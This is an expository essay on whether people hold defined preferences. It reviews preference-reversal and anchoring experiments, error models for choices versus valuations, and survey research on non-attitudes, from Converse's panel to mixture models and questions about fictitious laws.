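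Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether reduced reversals in 1996. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the two kinds of reversal have also become about equally common, as they would if people had a preference and made occasional random errors. This fits Plott's later hypothesis. But gambling experience alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same kind of reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

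A reversal shows an inconsistency, but the source could be the choice, either of the prices, or the person's whole way of ranking the bets. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated these possibilities by adding a cash amount between the two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $6. The researcher then offers a choice between $3.50 and each bet.

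If the person takes $3.50 rather than the long shot, $6 was too high a price for it. If they turn down $3.50 to keep the safe bet, $3 was too low. Both can be true at once. Otherwise, they prefer the long shot to the cash, the cash to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, so their choices go in a circle and no set of prices could match them.

Tversky and colleagues found that preference reversals occurred mainly because people overpriced the long shots. They concluded that people give more weight to a prize when stating a price than when choosing, because the prize and the price are both amounts of money.

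This makes it harder to infer that the person had no preference. If someone's choices among the two bets and the cash are consistent, they may have a ranking that they express badly in prices. But consistent choices also fit Slovic's view that people construct preferences when asked, and if he is right, there is no special reason to treat the choices as the true preferences.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

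The prices a person is willing to pay can also be consistent with each other and still depend on something irrelevant. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked whether the students would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

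Students' social security numbers should not have affected their offers, yet students with numbers above the median offered 57 to 107 percent more than the others, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But more than 95 percent of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lower-rated one.

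Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often begin with only a range of acceptable prices. They imagine a shopper who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. When asked whether she would buy the average wine for $25, she says yes for no particular reason. To be consistent, she now has to value the rare wine at more than $25. Her later answers may all follow sensibly from the first, although she could easily have said no.

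One experiment tested whether experience with an unpleasant sound would reduce the effect of the first price people considered. After 132 people heard the sound for 30 seconds, one group considered hearing it again for 10 cents, another considered doing so for 50 cents, and a third saw no amount. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group that saw no amount. Everyone had just heard the sound, so they knew what it was like. More experience with it didn't reduce the effect of the first amount.

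These results suggest that a person can have a defined preference about one pair of options and an undefined one about another. The students could rank the keyboard above the trackball, but many of them seemed to have no ranking of the keyboard against, say, $35 in cash. The product rankings show that the students knew what they wanted in those comparisons, but they are weak evidence about harder ones, since few people would prefer the worse of two wines.

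Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) used the same method in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) also reported weaker effects than the original study. Across many such experiments, irrelevant numbers have a moderate effect on average, smaller than the early studies suggested.

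The evidence on lotteries is mixed. As Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge, Johnson and Schkade found in 1989 that an irrelevant amount affected the value people put on a gamble. The tripling of the keyboard's price is therefore a poor guide to how much an irrelevant number usually matters. Smaller effects could mean that more people already have a price in mind, or that most people have a vague price that only some procedures can change.

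### How stable preferences can produce a reversal

People make mistakes, so some inconsistent answers are bound to occur even if everyone has a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered this in 1971. In their error model, a share p of people truly prefer the safe bet. Everyone has the same probability r of reporting the wrong preference when choosing, and the same probability s when pricing. The share of people who choose the safe bet but ask more for the long shot is then

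p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

The first term is people who prefer the safe bet and make a mistake in pricing. The second is people who prefer the long shot and make a mistake in choosing. If a, b, c and d are the four shares in the table above, read from left to right and top to bottom, the model implies

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side is at most 0.25, reached when half of the people prefer each bet. All three experiments give more than 0.25, with about 0.29 in the first. No value of p fits, so Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected error as the only explanation.

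Their model assumes that everyone is equally prone to error. Suppose instead that 60 percent of people lean toward the safe option and 40 percent toward the risky one, and that the two groups make different kinds of mistakes:

| | Share of people | Choose the safe option | Value the safe option higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean safe | 60% | 90% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Lean risky | 40% | 40% of the time | 10% of the time |
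| Everyone | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The share favouring the safe option is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 for choices and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40 for valuations. A majority therefore chooses the safe option while a majority values the risky option higher, although nobody's preference changed. Under both methods, each group favours the option it leans towards more often than not.

This population also produces the lopsided pattern of the early experiments. If each person's mistakes in choosing and valuing are independent, 36 percent of people will choose the safe option but value the risky one higher, and only 6 percent will do the opposite. In the 1971 experiment with real money, the figures were 32 and 5 percent. The formula for p(1 − p) gives 0.375 here, so the 1971 test would wrongly reject random error as the explanation.

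O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, developed this idea into a general test. In the simplest version, a person compares a lottery with a sure payment of y dollars. The person has an indifference value y\*, the sure payment that they would find exactly as good as the lottery. When choosing, they take the payment if

y ≥ y\* + ε_c,

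where ε_c is a random error. When asked what the lottery is worth, they state y\* + ε_v, with a different random error. If preferences are stable, y\* is the same in both tasks. The probability of favouring the payment is then

F_c(y − y\*) by choice and F_v(y − y\*) by valuation,

where F_c and F_v give the probability that each error is no larger than the amount in brackets.

For example, suppose someone thinks a 50 percent chance of $30 is worth $12, and a researcher offers $14 instead. If the person's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $5 for choices and $2 for valuations, they will choose the $14 about 66 percent of the time but state a value below $14 about 84 percent of the time. The two methods differ by 18 points because the choices are noisier than the valuations.

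If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the person can't favour different options under the two methods. Both probabilities must be at least one half when the payment is worth more to them than the lottery, and at most one half when it is worth less. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that stable preferences with symmetric errors permit any pair of probabilities on the same side of one half. If errors only have to average zero and may be lopsided, any pair of probabilities is possible, so no result could count against stable preferences.

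### Testing the old experiments again

Researchers rarely ask one person the same question often enough to measure these probabilities. They usually have only group totals, which may combine people with different preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which totals are possible under several sets of assumptions, then compared them with the results from two collections of experiments. The first contains 323 experiments from earlier research, nearly all of them on preference reversals. The second contains 424 experiments in which McGranaghan and colleagues collected choices and valuations from the same people for other purposes.

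In 72 percent of the first collection and 80 percent of the second, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing between the options than when valuing them. The table shows how often the difference was large enough to reject stable preferences at the 5 percent level. For the first row, the test covered only differences in the usual direction.

| Assumptions | Totals that stable preferences allow | Rejected among the 323 | Rejected among the 424 |
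|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods are equally noisy | The same total for both | 56% | 56% |
| Errors are symmetric | Totals up to 50 points apart | 3% | None |
| Errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences | A slightly smaller range | 9% | 0.5% |
| As above, and preferences are symmetric around the average | Both totals on the same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |

Even under the strictest assumptions about symmetry, 80 to 90 percent of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences. The example's totals of 70 and 40 percent would be consistent with stable preferences under the second and third sets of assumptions, but not under the last if the sample were large enough.

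The same reasoning weakens some well-known evidence for incomplete preferences. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean part of it for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them, 48 percent picked the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good, and only 12 percent of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. Both percentages are below one half, so they could come from people who mostly prefer the cheaper programme and whose choices are much noisier than their valuations.

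In the first 1971 experiment, the students chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time and asked a higher price for it than for the long shot 12 percent of the time. Since 51 percent is very close to half, these totals do not rule out stable preferences either. Most of the students could have preferred the long shots and chosen between the bets almost at random.

Other evidence from that experiment makes it less plausible that the students were choosing almost at random. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average was 2.94, and 65 percent of students never called a preference slight. Their ratings were just as high when their preferences reversed as when they were consistent. Students who were choosing almost at random would probably have noticed and rated their preferences lower, although some people may feel sure of an answer they have only just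 made up.

Even the strictest of the three symmetry conditions permits half of all possible combinations of totals, and the other two permit more. Preferences could change a good deal from one method to the other and still produce a permitted combination, so the 80 to 90 percent also shouldn't be read as the share of experiments in which preferences were stable.

### Linking each person's answers

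The second collection allows a stronger test because it links 68,448 choices to valuations by the same people. One of the new tests looks at people whose stated value for a lottery nearly equaled the payment they were offered. They should accept the payment half the time only if it equals the average value in the group.

Suppose the average person values a lottery at $18 and one person says $14. Some of the difference is probably error, so that person's real value is likely between the two, perhaps $16. If their preferences are stable, people in this position should choose a sure $14 over the lottery less than half the time. In the data, they took the safer option 55 percent of the time.

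O'Donoghue and colleagues then made stronger assumptions to estimate how much preferences differed between the methods. They assumed joint normality, which here means that preferences follow a bell curve across people, and that errors also follow bell curves and are independent of preferences and of each other. They sorted the experiments into 84 groupings, averaging 815 people each. Within a grouping, everyone valued the same lottery, but the alternative offered in the choice varied. This variation let them estimate the average indifference value separately for choices and for valuations. If preferences are stable, the two averages should be equal.

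They rejected equality in 65 of the 84 groupings (77 percent) with one estimation method and in 69 (82 percent) with another. The data now looked mostly inconsistent with stable preferences, though they had earlier looked mostly consistent.

The differences did not follow the traditional pattern, however. People were more cautious when choosing than when valuing in about half of the groupings, and less cautious in the other half. When they compared a guaranteed payment with a two-outcome lottery, they tended to be more cautious in their choices, but with a three-outcome lottery they tended to be more cautious in their valuations. Comparisons between two lotteries showed no consistent direction. An explanation based only on overpricing long shots would not predict this variety.

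Some of the 65 or 69 rejections may also reflect the assumption of a bell curve rather than changing preferences. A bell curve is symmetric around its average, but the median stated value was $2.77 above the average. The estimated correlation between people's preferences under the two methods was at least 0.31 to 0.42 in the middle half of the groupings, and the true correlation could be higher because error reduces the estimate. Choices were about twice as variable as valuations, which suggests that choices contain more error if preferences are stable.

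Even a real difference between the averages would not show that people lack preferences. If everyone's stated value were $5 too high, a researcher could subtract $5 and recover the ranking that people's choices express. A reversal is better evidence of an undefined preference when the person's answer depends on the method and researchers have no independent reason to trust one method more.

### Designing a better comparison

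A researcher who wants to know whether particular people have a preference should collect both measures from the same people. With two separate groups, the researcher can compare only the groups' totals, which can reverse even if no individual's preference does. In RLHF, for example, a person could choose between two responses on one occasion and score each response separately on another.

Each measure also needs repeating. If a person has a stable preference and makes symmetric, independent errors, the probability that they choose one option all n times and value the other higher all n times is at most (1/2)^n. That limit is 12.5 percent for three repetitions, about 3 percent for five, and below 0.1 percent for ten. The student's three reversals in a row are therefore less conclusive than they seem. Even with five repetitions, as many as 31 people in a study of 1,000 could show a perfect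 reversal by chance, and the analysis has to allow for that.

The calculation doesn't work if people remember their earlier answers and try to match them. Lichtenstein and Slovic reminded their students on purpose, which was a good way to encourage careful thought but made the three answers less independent. Spreading the questions over several days and mixing them with other questions is better. Half the people should begin with choices and half with valuations, because a first answer can influence the rest, as it may have done for the business students.

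Finally, before looking at the results, researchers should write down whether they assume that one method may be noisier than the other, that some people may be noisier than others, and that errors may lean in one direction. The condition that both probabilities fall on the same side of one half holds whenever the errors under the two methods have the same median, which is a slightly weaker requirement than symmetry. The condition fails if people systematically overprice long shots. A researcher who expects this bias can offer cash in place of each bet, as in the 1990 experiment, and see whether the person's choices agree with each other.

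Suppose someone goes through all of this and, in ten trials of each method, always chooses the safe bet but always values the long shot higher. Random error is then a very poor explanation. The researcher could show the person both sets of answers, explain the conflict without suggesting which is right, and repeat the questions a few weeks later. If the person settles on one bet under both methods, they have a defined preference from then on. If they keep reversing, it would be wrong to say they prefer either bet, even if a model could predict every answer they give.

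## Asking the same people again: opinions, non-attitudes and error

Comparing people's choices with their prices requires two ways of asking. A simpler check is to ask the same people the same question several times and count how often they give the same answer. Someone who supports public housing in one interview and opposes it in the next may have changed their mind, misread the question, or had no opinion either time. Survey researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude. They have argued since the 1960s about how many inconsistent answers are non-attitudes, and much of the argument concerns a single set of interviews.

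### Converse's panel

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked the same Americans about eight political issues, including school desegregation, foreign aid and job guarantees. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Party loyalty was much more stable than opinion on any of the issues.

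Converse doubted that many people had changed their minds. Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, that the overall percentages on each side hardly moved. If many people had changed their minds, the switches in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly.

Converse's second reason came from the timing of the changes. Suppose people split evenly on a question, and 30 percent of each side change their minds every two years. After two years, 70 percent will be on their original side. After four years, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent will be, with 49 percent never having moved and 9 percent having moved and come back. The correlation between their original and current answers, which is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, falls from 0.4 after two years to 0.16 after four. Under steady change like this, older answers are less informative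 about current ones than recent answers are.

Converse found no such decline. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. He could think of only two simple mixtures of behaviour that would produce this result. In one, some people deliberately switch sides at every interview, which he dismissed as absurd. In the other, which he called the black-and-white model, some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. People with fixed opinions give the same answer however long the gap, and random answerers are no less consistent after four years than after two, so the correlation stays the same.

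Converse tested the model on the question that had the least stable answers of the eight. The question was whether private businesses, rather than the government, should be in charge of "things like electric power and housing". He chose it because people who understood the dispute were unlikely to change sides, no event in those years gave them much reason to, and the subject was remote enough from daily life that many people would give meaningless answers.

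If the model is right, everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 answered at random, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should be uncorrelated. Those who did not switch include people with fixed opinions and people who happened to give the same random answer twice, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should be correlated, but imperfectly. Converse calculated that the two correlations should be 0.00 and 0.47, and the observed values were 0.004 and 0.49.

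The other seven issues fitted less well. For these, the two correlations might be about 0.07 and 0.35, and Converse suggested that a small third group had really changed their minds. He estimated that less than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on power and housing, and that people with real opinions were not a clear majority on any issue. The groups also contained different people on different issues. A non-attitude in this sense is a person's lack of a real opinion on a particular question, so someone who gives random answers about housing may have firm views about schools.

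### Unclear questions and noisy answers

Critics replied that people did have opinions and that the survey had measured them badly. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes on public policy. They argued that a person with a stable attitude can give somewhat different answers on different days, because of passing influences and because neither the person nor the question can pin the attitude down exactly. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, applied a statistical model of such errors to Converse's panel and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions.

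The reasoning can be seen in a simple calculation that David Heise published in 1969. Suppose each recorded answer is the person's true position plus a random error. The errors reduce every correlation by the same factor, known as the reliability of the question. If r₁₂, r₂₃ and r₁₃ are the correlations between the first and second, second and third, and first and third interviews, then under Heise's assumptions

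reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃.

Dividing an observed correlation by the reliability gives the correlation between people's true positions. If all three correlations are 0.24, the reliability is also 0.24, and the corrected correlation is 0.24 / 0.24 = 1, which means true positions have not changed at all. If the four-year correlation had instead fallen to 0.24², or about 0.06, the reliability would be 1 and all of the inconsistency would count as real change.

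The formula therefore treats the lack of decline as evidence for perfectly stable opinions, whereas Converse took it as evidence that some people answer at random. Both sides agree that few people changed their minds. The formula has no separate category for people without opinions, so it counts their random answers as errors in measuring a position. Smith makes a related criticism of Pierce and Rose. If researchers assume from the start that a stable attitude lies behind each response, every inconsistent answer will fit that assumption.

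The two sides disagree about who should be making the errors. A vague question should confuse nearly everyone, whereas non-attitudes should be concentrated among people who know or care little about the subject. Achen looked for such differences and found only slight ones. Converse had found a larger difference by looking at people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty. The same wording that produced erratic answers in the whole sample seemed to work well for people who cared about the issue.

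Converse also believed that politicians would be far more consistent than the public. Nobody had interviewed members of Congress repeatedly, so he estimated from their votes that about 18 in 20 would take the same side after two years. Smith adds that the questions put to congressional candidates often differed from those put to the public. On housing, for example, candidates had to say whether they approved of federal funds for public housing or thought private effort could do the job better. The public's question was less clear because it asked about "things like electric power and housing" together, and a person might reasonably want private housing and public electricity.

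### Why a third interview does not settle it

Converse and his critics had three interviews per person, but in the simplest case the third interview doesn't help tell their explanations apart. Suppose researchers ask a yes-no question, people split evenly, and 70 percent give the same answer in a second interview.

In Model 1, a share f of people have firm views, half on each side, and always report them. Everyone else tosses a coin. The firm people always repeat their answer and the others do so half the time, so

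f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.7, which gives f = 0.4.

In Model 2, everyone has a view, again half on each side, and reports the wrong answer with probability e. A person repeats an answer by being right twice or wrong twice, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.7, which gives e = (1 − √0.4)/2, or about 0.184.

In Model 1, therefore, 40 percent of people have firm views and 60 percent have none. In Model 2, everyone has a view and misreports it 18.4 percent of the time. Both models assume that nobody's view really changes, that errors are equally likely in either direction, and that a person's earlier answers do not influence later ones.

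A coin-tosser gives the same answer three times with probability 1/4, so Model 1 predicts that 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 55 percent of people will do so. For Model 2, note that (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e), so e(1 − e) must be 0.15. The prediction is then

(1 − e)³ + e³ = 1 − 3e(1 − e) = 1 − 0.45 = 55 percent.

Any other explanation with the same 70 percent agreement would also predict that 55 percent of people give the same answer three times. Three answers form three pairs. All three pairs match if the answers are the same, and exactly one matches if they split two to one. If T is the share of people who give the same answer three times, the average number of matching pairs per person is 3T + (1 − T). Since 70 percent of pairs match, this average is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so T is 0.55.

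This limits what Converse's test can prove. If nobody changes their mind and each person has a fixed probability of saying yes, then for someone who said yes once and no once, the order of those answers doesn't help predict the third. The 1958 and 1960 answers of people who had switched sides will therefore be unrelated whether those people had no opinion or reported their opinions badly. In the evenly split example, the correlation among people who had not switched is also the same under both models, at about 0.57. The close match between prediction and result is good evidence that few people changed their minds about power and housing, but much weaker evidence that most of them had no opinion. With an uneven split, three interviews can distinguish the models, but only if coin-tossers divide 50-50 and errors are equally common in both directions.

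### What a fourth interview adds

With four interviews, the two models make different predictions. Of the 16 possible sequences of four answers, six contain two of each, so a coin-tosser gives each answer twice with probability 6/16. Model 1 therefore predicts that 0.6 × 6/16 = 22.5 percent of people will give each answer twice. Model 2 predicts 6e²(1 − e)² = 6 × 0.15² = 13.5 percent.

| Four answers | Model 1: 40% firm, 60% toss coins | Model 2: everyone has a view and errs 18.4% of the time |
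|---|---|---|
| All the same | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 30% | 42% |
| Two of each | 22.5% | 13.5% |

If Model 1 is true, a test based only on the share of people who split evenly needs about 180 people for a 90 percent chance of rejecting Model 2 at the usual 5 percent level.

The two models are the extremes. If 70 percent of people repeat their answer and the other assumptions hold, the share who split two and two cannot be below 13.5 percent or above 22.5 percent. It is lowest when everyone is equally error-prone and highest when everyone is either perfectly consistent or tossing a coin. A real survey will probably fall between these limits, and then the ambiguity returns. These two populations both produce an even split about 18 percent of the time:

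- Forty percent of people misreport their view 5 percent of the time, and the other 60 percent misreport theirs 32 percent of the time.
- Forty-one percent of people toss a coin, and the other 59 percent misreport their view 9 percent of the time.

Everyone in the first population has a view, while two-fifths of the second have none. Their shares in the other two rows of the table also differ by only a fraction of a percentage point. A fifth interview would not help tell the populations apart, for much the same reason that a third adds nothing to the first two. A sixth would help, but the differences would be small and the survey would need many more people.

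Classifying one person is harder still, so researchers can estimate how many people lack a view without being able to say who they are. Under Model 1, someone who gives the same answer twice has a 57 percent chance of holding a firm opinion, rising to 73 percent after three identical answers and 84 percent after four. Someone who answers yes twice and no twice must be a coin-tosser under Model 1 but has a real opinion under Model 2.

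### Mixture models

A finite mixture model extends this approach to more than two groups. Researchers assume that there are several types of people, each with its own probability of giving each possible sequence of answers. They then estimate the group sizes and probabilities that best fit the observed sequences. *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (Hill and Kriesi, 2001) adds a third group to Converse's two, for people who change their opinion for a reason and then keep the new one.

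A related article, *Accommodating Missing Data in Mixture Models for Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, applied a model with the same three groups to Swiss citizens who said four times over nearly two years whether they would support policies to reduce pollution. It calls the third group "durable changers". An example would be someone who learns how a fuel tax would work and then starts to support it. Converse's original model would have to treat that person as answering at random.

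The order of the answers helps to identify such people. A durable changer who moves halfway through says yes, yes, no, no, or the reverse. But a third of coin-tossers who split their answers evenly also give one of these two orders, so the pattern is weak evidence at best. If 60 percent of people toss coins, 30 percent are firm, and 10 percent change their minds once, at a random point and in either direction, someone who says yes, yes, no, no is about twice as likely to be a coin-tosser as a durable changer.

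Freeder, Lenz and Turney describe the results of these mixture models as closer to Converse's account than to measurement error. This evidence carries considerable weight because four interviews can distinguish explanations that three cannot. But a mixture model sorts people only into the groups its designers specify, so if many people in the random group lean slightly one way, the model may still classify them as having no opinion.

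### Averaging many questions

In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on related subjects, such as 25 economic questions from a 1992–96 American panel, and compared the averages from the two years. Random errors on different questions tend to cancel out. If the error in one answer varies as much as people's true positions do, single answers from two interviews will have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging four questions with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the correlation to 1/1.25 = 0.8. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that the averages were much more stable than the single answers and concluded that most people have stable opinions on broad areas of policy.

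Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, object that averaging removes randomness from any source. They model a recorded answer as the true attitude plus three kinds of noise: measurement error, chance variation in which considerations come to mind (the mechanism Zaller and Feldman proposed), and randomness in the answers of people who don't know where the parties or candidates stand on the issue. Averaging over more questions reduces all three, so a more stable average does not show which one made the individual answers unstable.

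An extreme case makes the objection clearer. Suppose each person leans left or right in general but has a real opinion on only five of 25 questions, always in line with that leaning, and answers the other 20 by tossing a coin. On any one question, only a fifth of people have a view, and the correlation between interviews is 0.2. But the five real answers all push a person's average in the same direction while the coin tosses mostly cancel out, so the correlation between averages is 25/(25 + 20), or about 0.56, even though each person still has a real opinion on only five questions.

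Freeder and colleagues' results for the least informed fifth of the 1992–96 panel look similar. The correlation rose from 0.22 for single questions to 0.52 for all 25. Among the best informed fifth, it rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The similarity shows that a stable average is compatible with having no view on most of the questions in it. It does not show that the least informed group were answering at random on 20 of the 25 questions, because other mixtures of error and opinion could produce the same figures. Averaging is the right method for finding out whether a person is economically left-wing, but it cannot show whether that person has an opinion about electric power.

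### Knowing where the parties stand

Earlier researchers had compared politically knowledgeable people with everyone else and often found only modest differences in stability, which seemed to favour the measurement-error account. Freeder and colleagues suspected that their predecessors had measured the wrong kind of knowledge. Someone may know how long a senator's term lasts without knowing which party wants higher taxes on the rich. So they used surveys that asked people to place themselves and the parties or candidates on the same policy scales. They counted a person as knowledgeable about an issue if that person put the two sides in the right order in both interviews.

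Their surveys covered the United States from the 1970s to 2016 and Britain from 1992 to 2001. In six comparisons that averaged four economic questions, stability rose steeply with the number of issues a person passed:

| Issues on which the person placed the parties correctly | Average correlation between the two interviews |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| One | 0.44 |
| Two | 0.52 |
| Three | 0.67 |
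| Four | 0.82 |

Using four questions instead of one raised the correlation by only 0.18 on average. It hardly rose for people who had placed the parties wrongly on every issue, although averaging their answers should have removed much of the measurement error.

The pattern also held within individuals. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties stood on it. This comparison rules out explanations based on fixed traits, such as being generally inattentive in interviews. The result also fits Converse's idea that people have views on some subjects and none on others.

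Freeder and colleagues then divided people who knew the parties' positions according to whether they agreed with their own party. On most issues, only those who agreed had stable opinions, though abortion, marijuana and a few other subjects were exceptions. Because knowing the parties' positions seemed not to be enough without agreement, they lowered their estimate of the share of Americans with stable views on a typical issue from 25–50 percent to 20–40 percent.

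The second estimate is less secure than the first, because random error can produce the same difference between those who agree and those who disagree. Suppose 80 percent of a party's supporters really share its position, 20 percent oppose it, and everyone misreports their view 15 percent of the time. In the first interview, 29 percent will appear to disagree with the party, but 12 of those 29 points are people who agree but misreported their view. Most of them will answer correctly next time and appear to have changed their minds. People recorded as disagreeing will therefore repeat their answer only 56 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for those recorded as agreeing, even though everyone has a fixed view and the same error rate.

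Measurement error explains the table less easily. To produce those figures, the questions would have to be far vaguer to people who don't know the parties' positions than to people who do. That may be true, but it makes the two accounts similar. Converse argued that reliability cannot be a property of the question alone if the same question works perfectly for one group and fails completely for another. If a question about federal housing policy is vague to someone because they have never thought about the subject, "unclear question" and "no opinion" describe much the same situation.

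Stable answers can also have more than one explanation. Freeder and colleagues do not claim that knowledge of the parties causes stability. Some people choose a party because of an issue they care about. Others learn their party's position and adopt it, or think of it when an interviewer wants an answer. People who follow their party will answer consistently for as long as its position stays the same, whether or not they prefer the policy themselves. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could check whether people's answers change when their party reverses its position, or when the question separates the policy from the party.

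More recent evidence to the contrary comes from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), a study of simulated survey respondents that took part of its human benchmark from an earlier survey. In that survey, 622 online workers answered 14 questions about subjects such as climate policy, taxes and veterans' care, and most answered again ten days later. The answers of weak partisans were no less reliable than those of strong ones. Bang and colleagues take this as a sign that less engaged people have unusual but stable opinions. However, strength of partisanship is not the same as knowing what the parties want, and ten days is a short time. Freeder and colleagues found higher stability in their own survey, where the interviews were less than four months apart, than in most of the surveys that spanned several years.

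### Indifferent, torn or without a view

Even perfect data about repeated answers could not show whether a person who says yes half the time is indifferent between the two policies, torn between strong reasons on each side, or without any view. In a long note, Converse accepted that his figures were consistent with his random answerers being torn, but he thought it absurd that one question could leave some people completely certain and put everyone else in "perfect and exquisite conflict", with nobody in between. The calculations above weaken this argument, because his figures did not rule out people in between.

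Converse also described a possible way to tell the groups apart. If the researcher makes one side of the question easier to accept, people who are torn should lean toward it and answer more consistently. People with no view should keep answering at random, at least if the changed question still describes a realistic policy. He assumed that his random group would keep answering this way but did not test it.

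Researchers could run such a test by changing the policy itself in small steps, for example by asking about a housing programme that costs $100 per household, then $95, then $50, on separate occasions. As with the free glass of wine in the restaurant, $5 should be enough to win over an indifferent person who cares about money. A torn person may not respond to $5 but probably will to $50. Someone with no view of the programme may respond to neither. If they do start to say yes at $50, their answer may only reflect a preference for saving money, which tells the researcher little about their view of public housing.

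Memory can make people without a view look consistent. Suppose nobody has an opinion, but 40 percent of people remember what they said last time and repeat it. The other 60 percent toss a coin and match their first answer half the time, so 70 percent repeat their answer overall, as in the two models above. Memory probably doesn't explain Converse's results, because people should remember a two-year-old answer better than a four-year-old one, yet answers correlated about equally over both gaps. It is a more plausible explanation when the interviews are only ten days apart. Longer gaps reduce the problem but give people more time to change their minds.

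A real change of view can look like the absence of one. As Zaller and Feldman note, two interviews are not enough to distinguish a lasting change of attitude from random variation. People can also change without new information. Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026), in *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people solved the same 64 logic problems twice, a week apart. Nobody told them which answers were right, yet many did better the second time. A researcher who looked only at consistency would have counted those improvements as noise. The researchers could recognise the improvement because logic problems have correct answers. Political opinions and tastes do not, so the best available check is to keep asking after the change. A person who says no, then yes, and then yes at every later interview has probably formed a view, but it may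 take a year or more of further interviews to find out.

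## Letting people say they have no view

Repeated interviews cannot show whether someone who wavers is indifferent, torn or without a view, partly because the interviewer accepts only yes or no. A simple remedy is to accept other answers, so that researchers can see who declines to choose, on which questions, and whether they still decline when they lose something by it. But people may also decline because they are indifferent, hedging, short of facts or tired of the questionnaire, so each way of letting them decline needs its own checks.

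### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Questions about imaginary laws are useful because nobody can already have an opinion on them. The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item about a magazine's account of the survey.

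In a version published in 1980, interviewers gave people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion before asking about the act. Only about one in ten then gave an opinion, so this filter removed roughly 70 percent of the opinions that could not have been real. The experiment cannot show how many genuine opinions a filter removes, because nobody could have had a genuine opinion on this question.

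Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, repeated the exercise in Britain. Interviewers asked some people about a "Monetary Control Bill" and others about an "Agricultural Trade Bill", neither of which existed. The answer card ran from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with "neither support nor oppose" in the middle, and did not include "don't know". Fifteen percent supported or opposed the first bill, and 11 percent the second. Another fifth to a quarter chose the middle answer. Sturgis and Smith suspect that many of them did so to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill.

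The sides people took followed patterns, whereas Converse had supposed that such choices were random. Twice as many people supported the monetary bill as opposed it. Labour voters were more likely than others to support the agricultural bill, perhaps because they thought it concerned aid to poor countries. People who said they were interested in politics took sides more often, especially if the interviewer had just asked about their interest, but people who knew more about politics took sides less often. Sturgis and Smith conclude that people guess what such a question means and answer based on that guess.

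People can give an answer of this kind consistently when the question is repeated. A Labour voter who thinks the bill is about aid may support it in every interview, for the same sensible reason, even though her preference is about aid and she has none about the bill. A researcher could discover this by asking what she thought the bill was about, or by telling her it was about something else and asking again.

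### What a "don't know" option removes

Many survey organisations leave out "don't know" because of a study by Krosnick and colleagues (2002), which analysed face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990. It found that offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. The researchers attributed this to satisficing, which means settling for an easy answer instead of working out a better one. On this account, many people who say "don't know" do have a view or could easily reach one.

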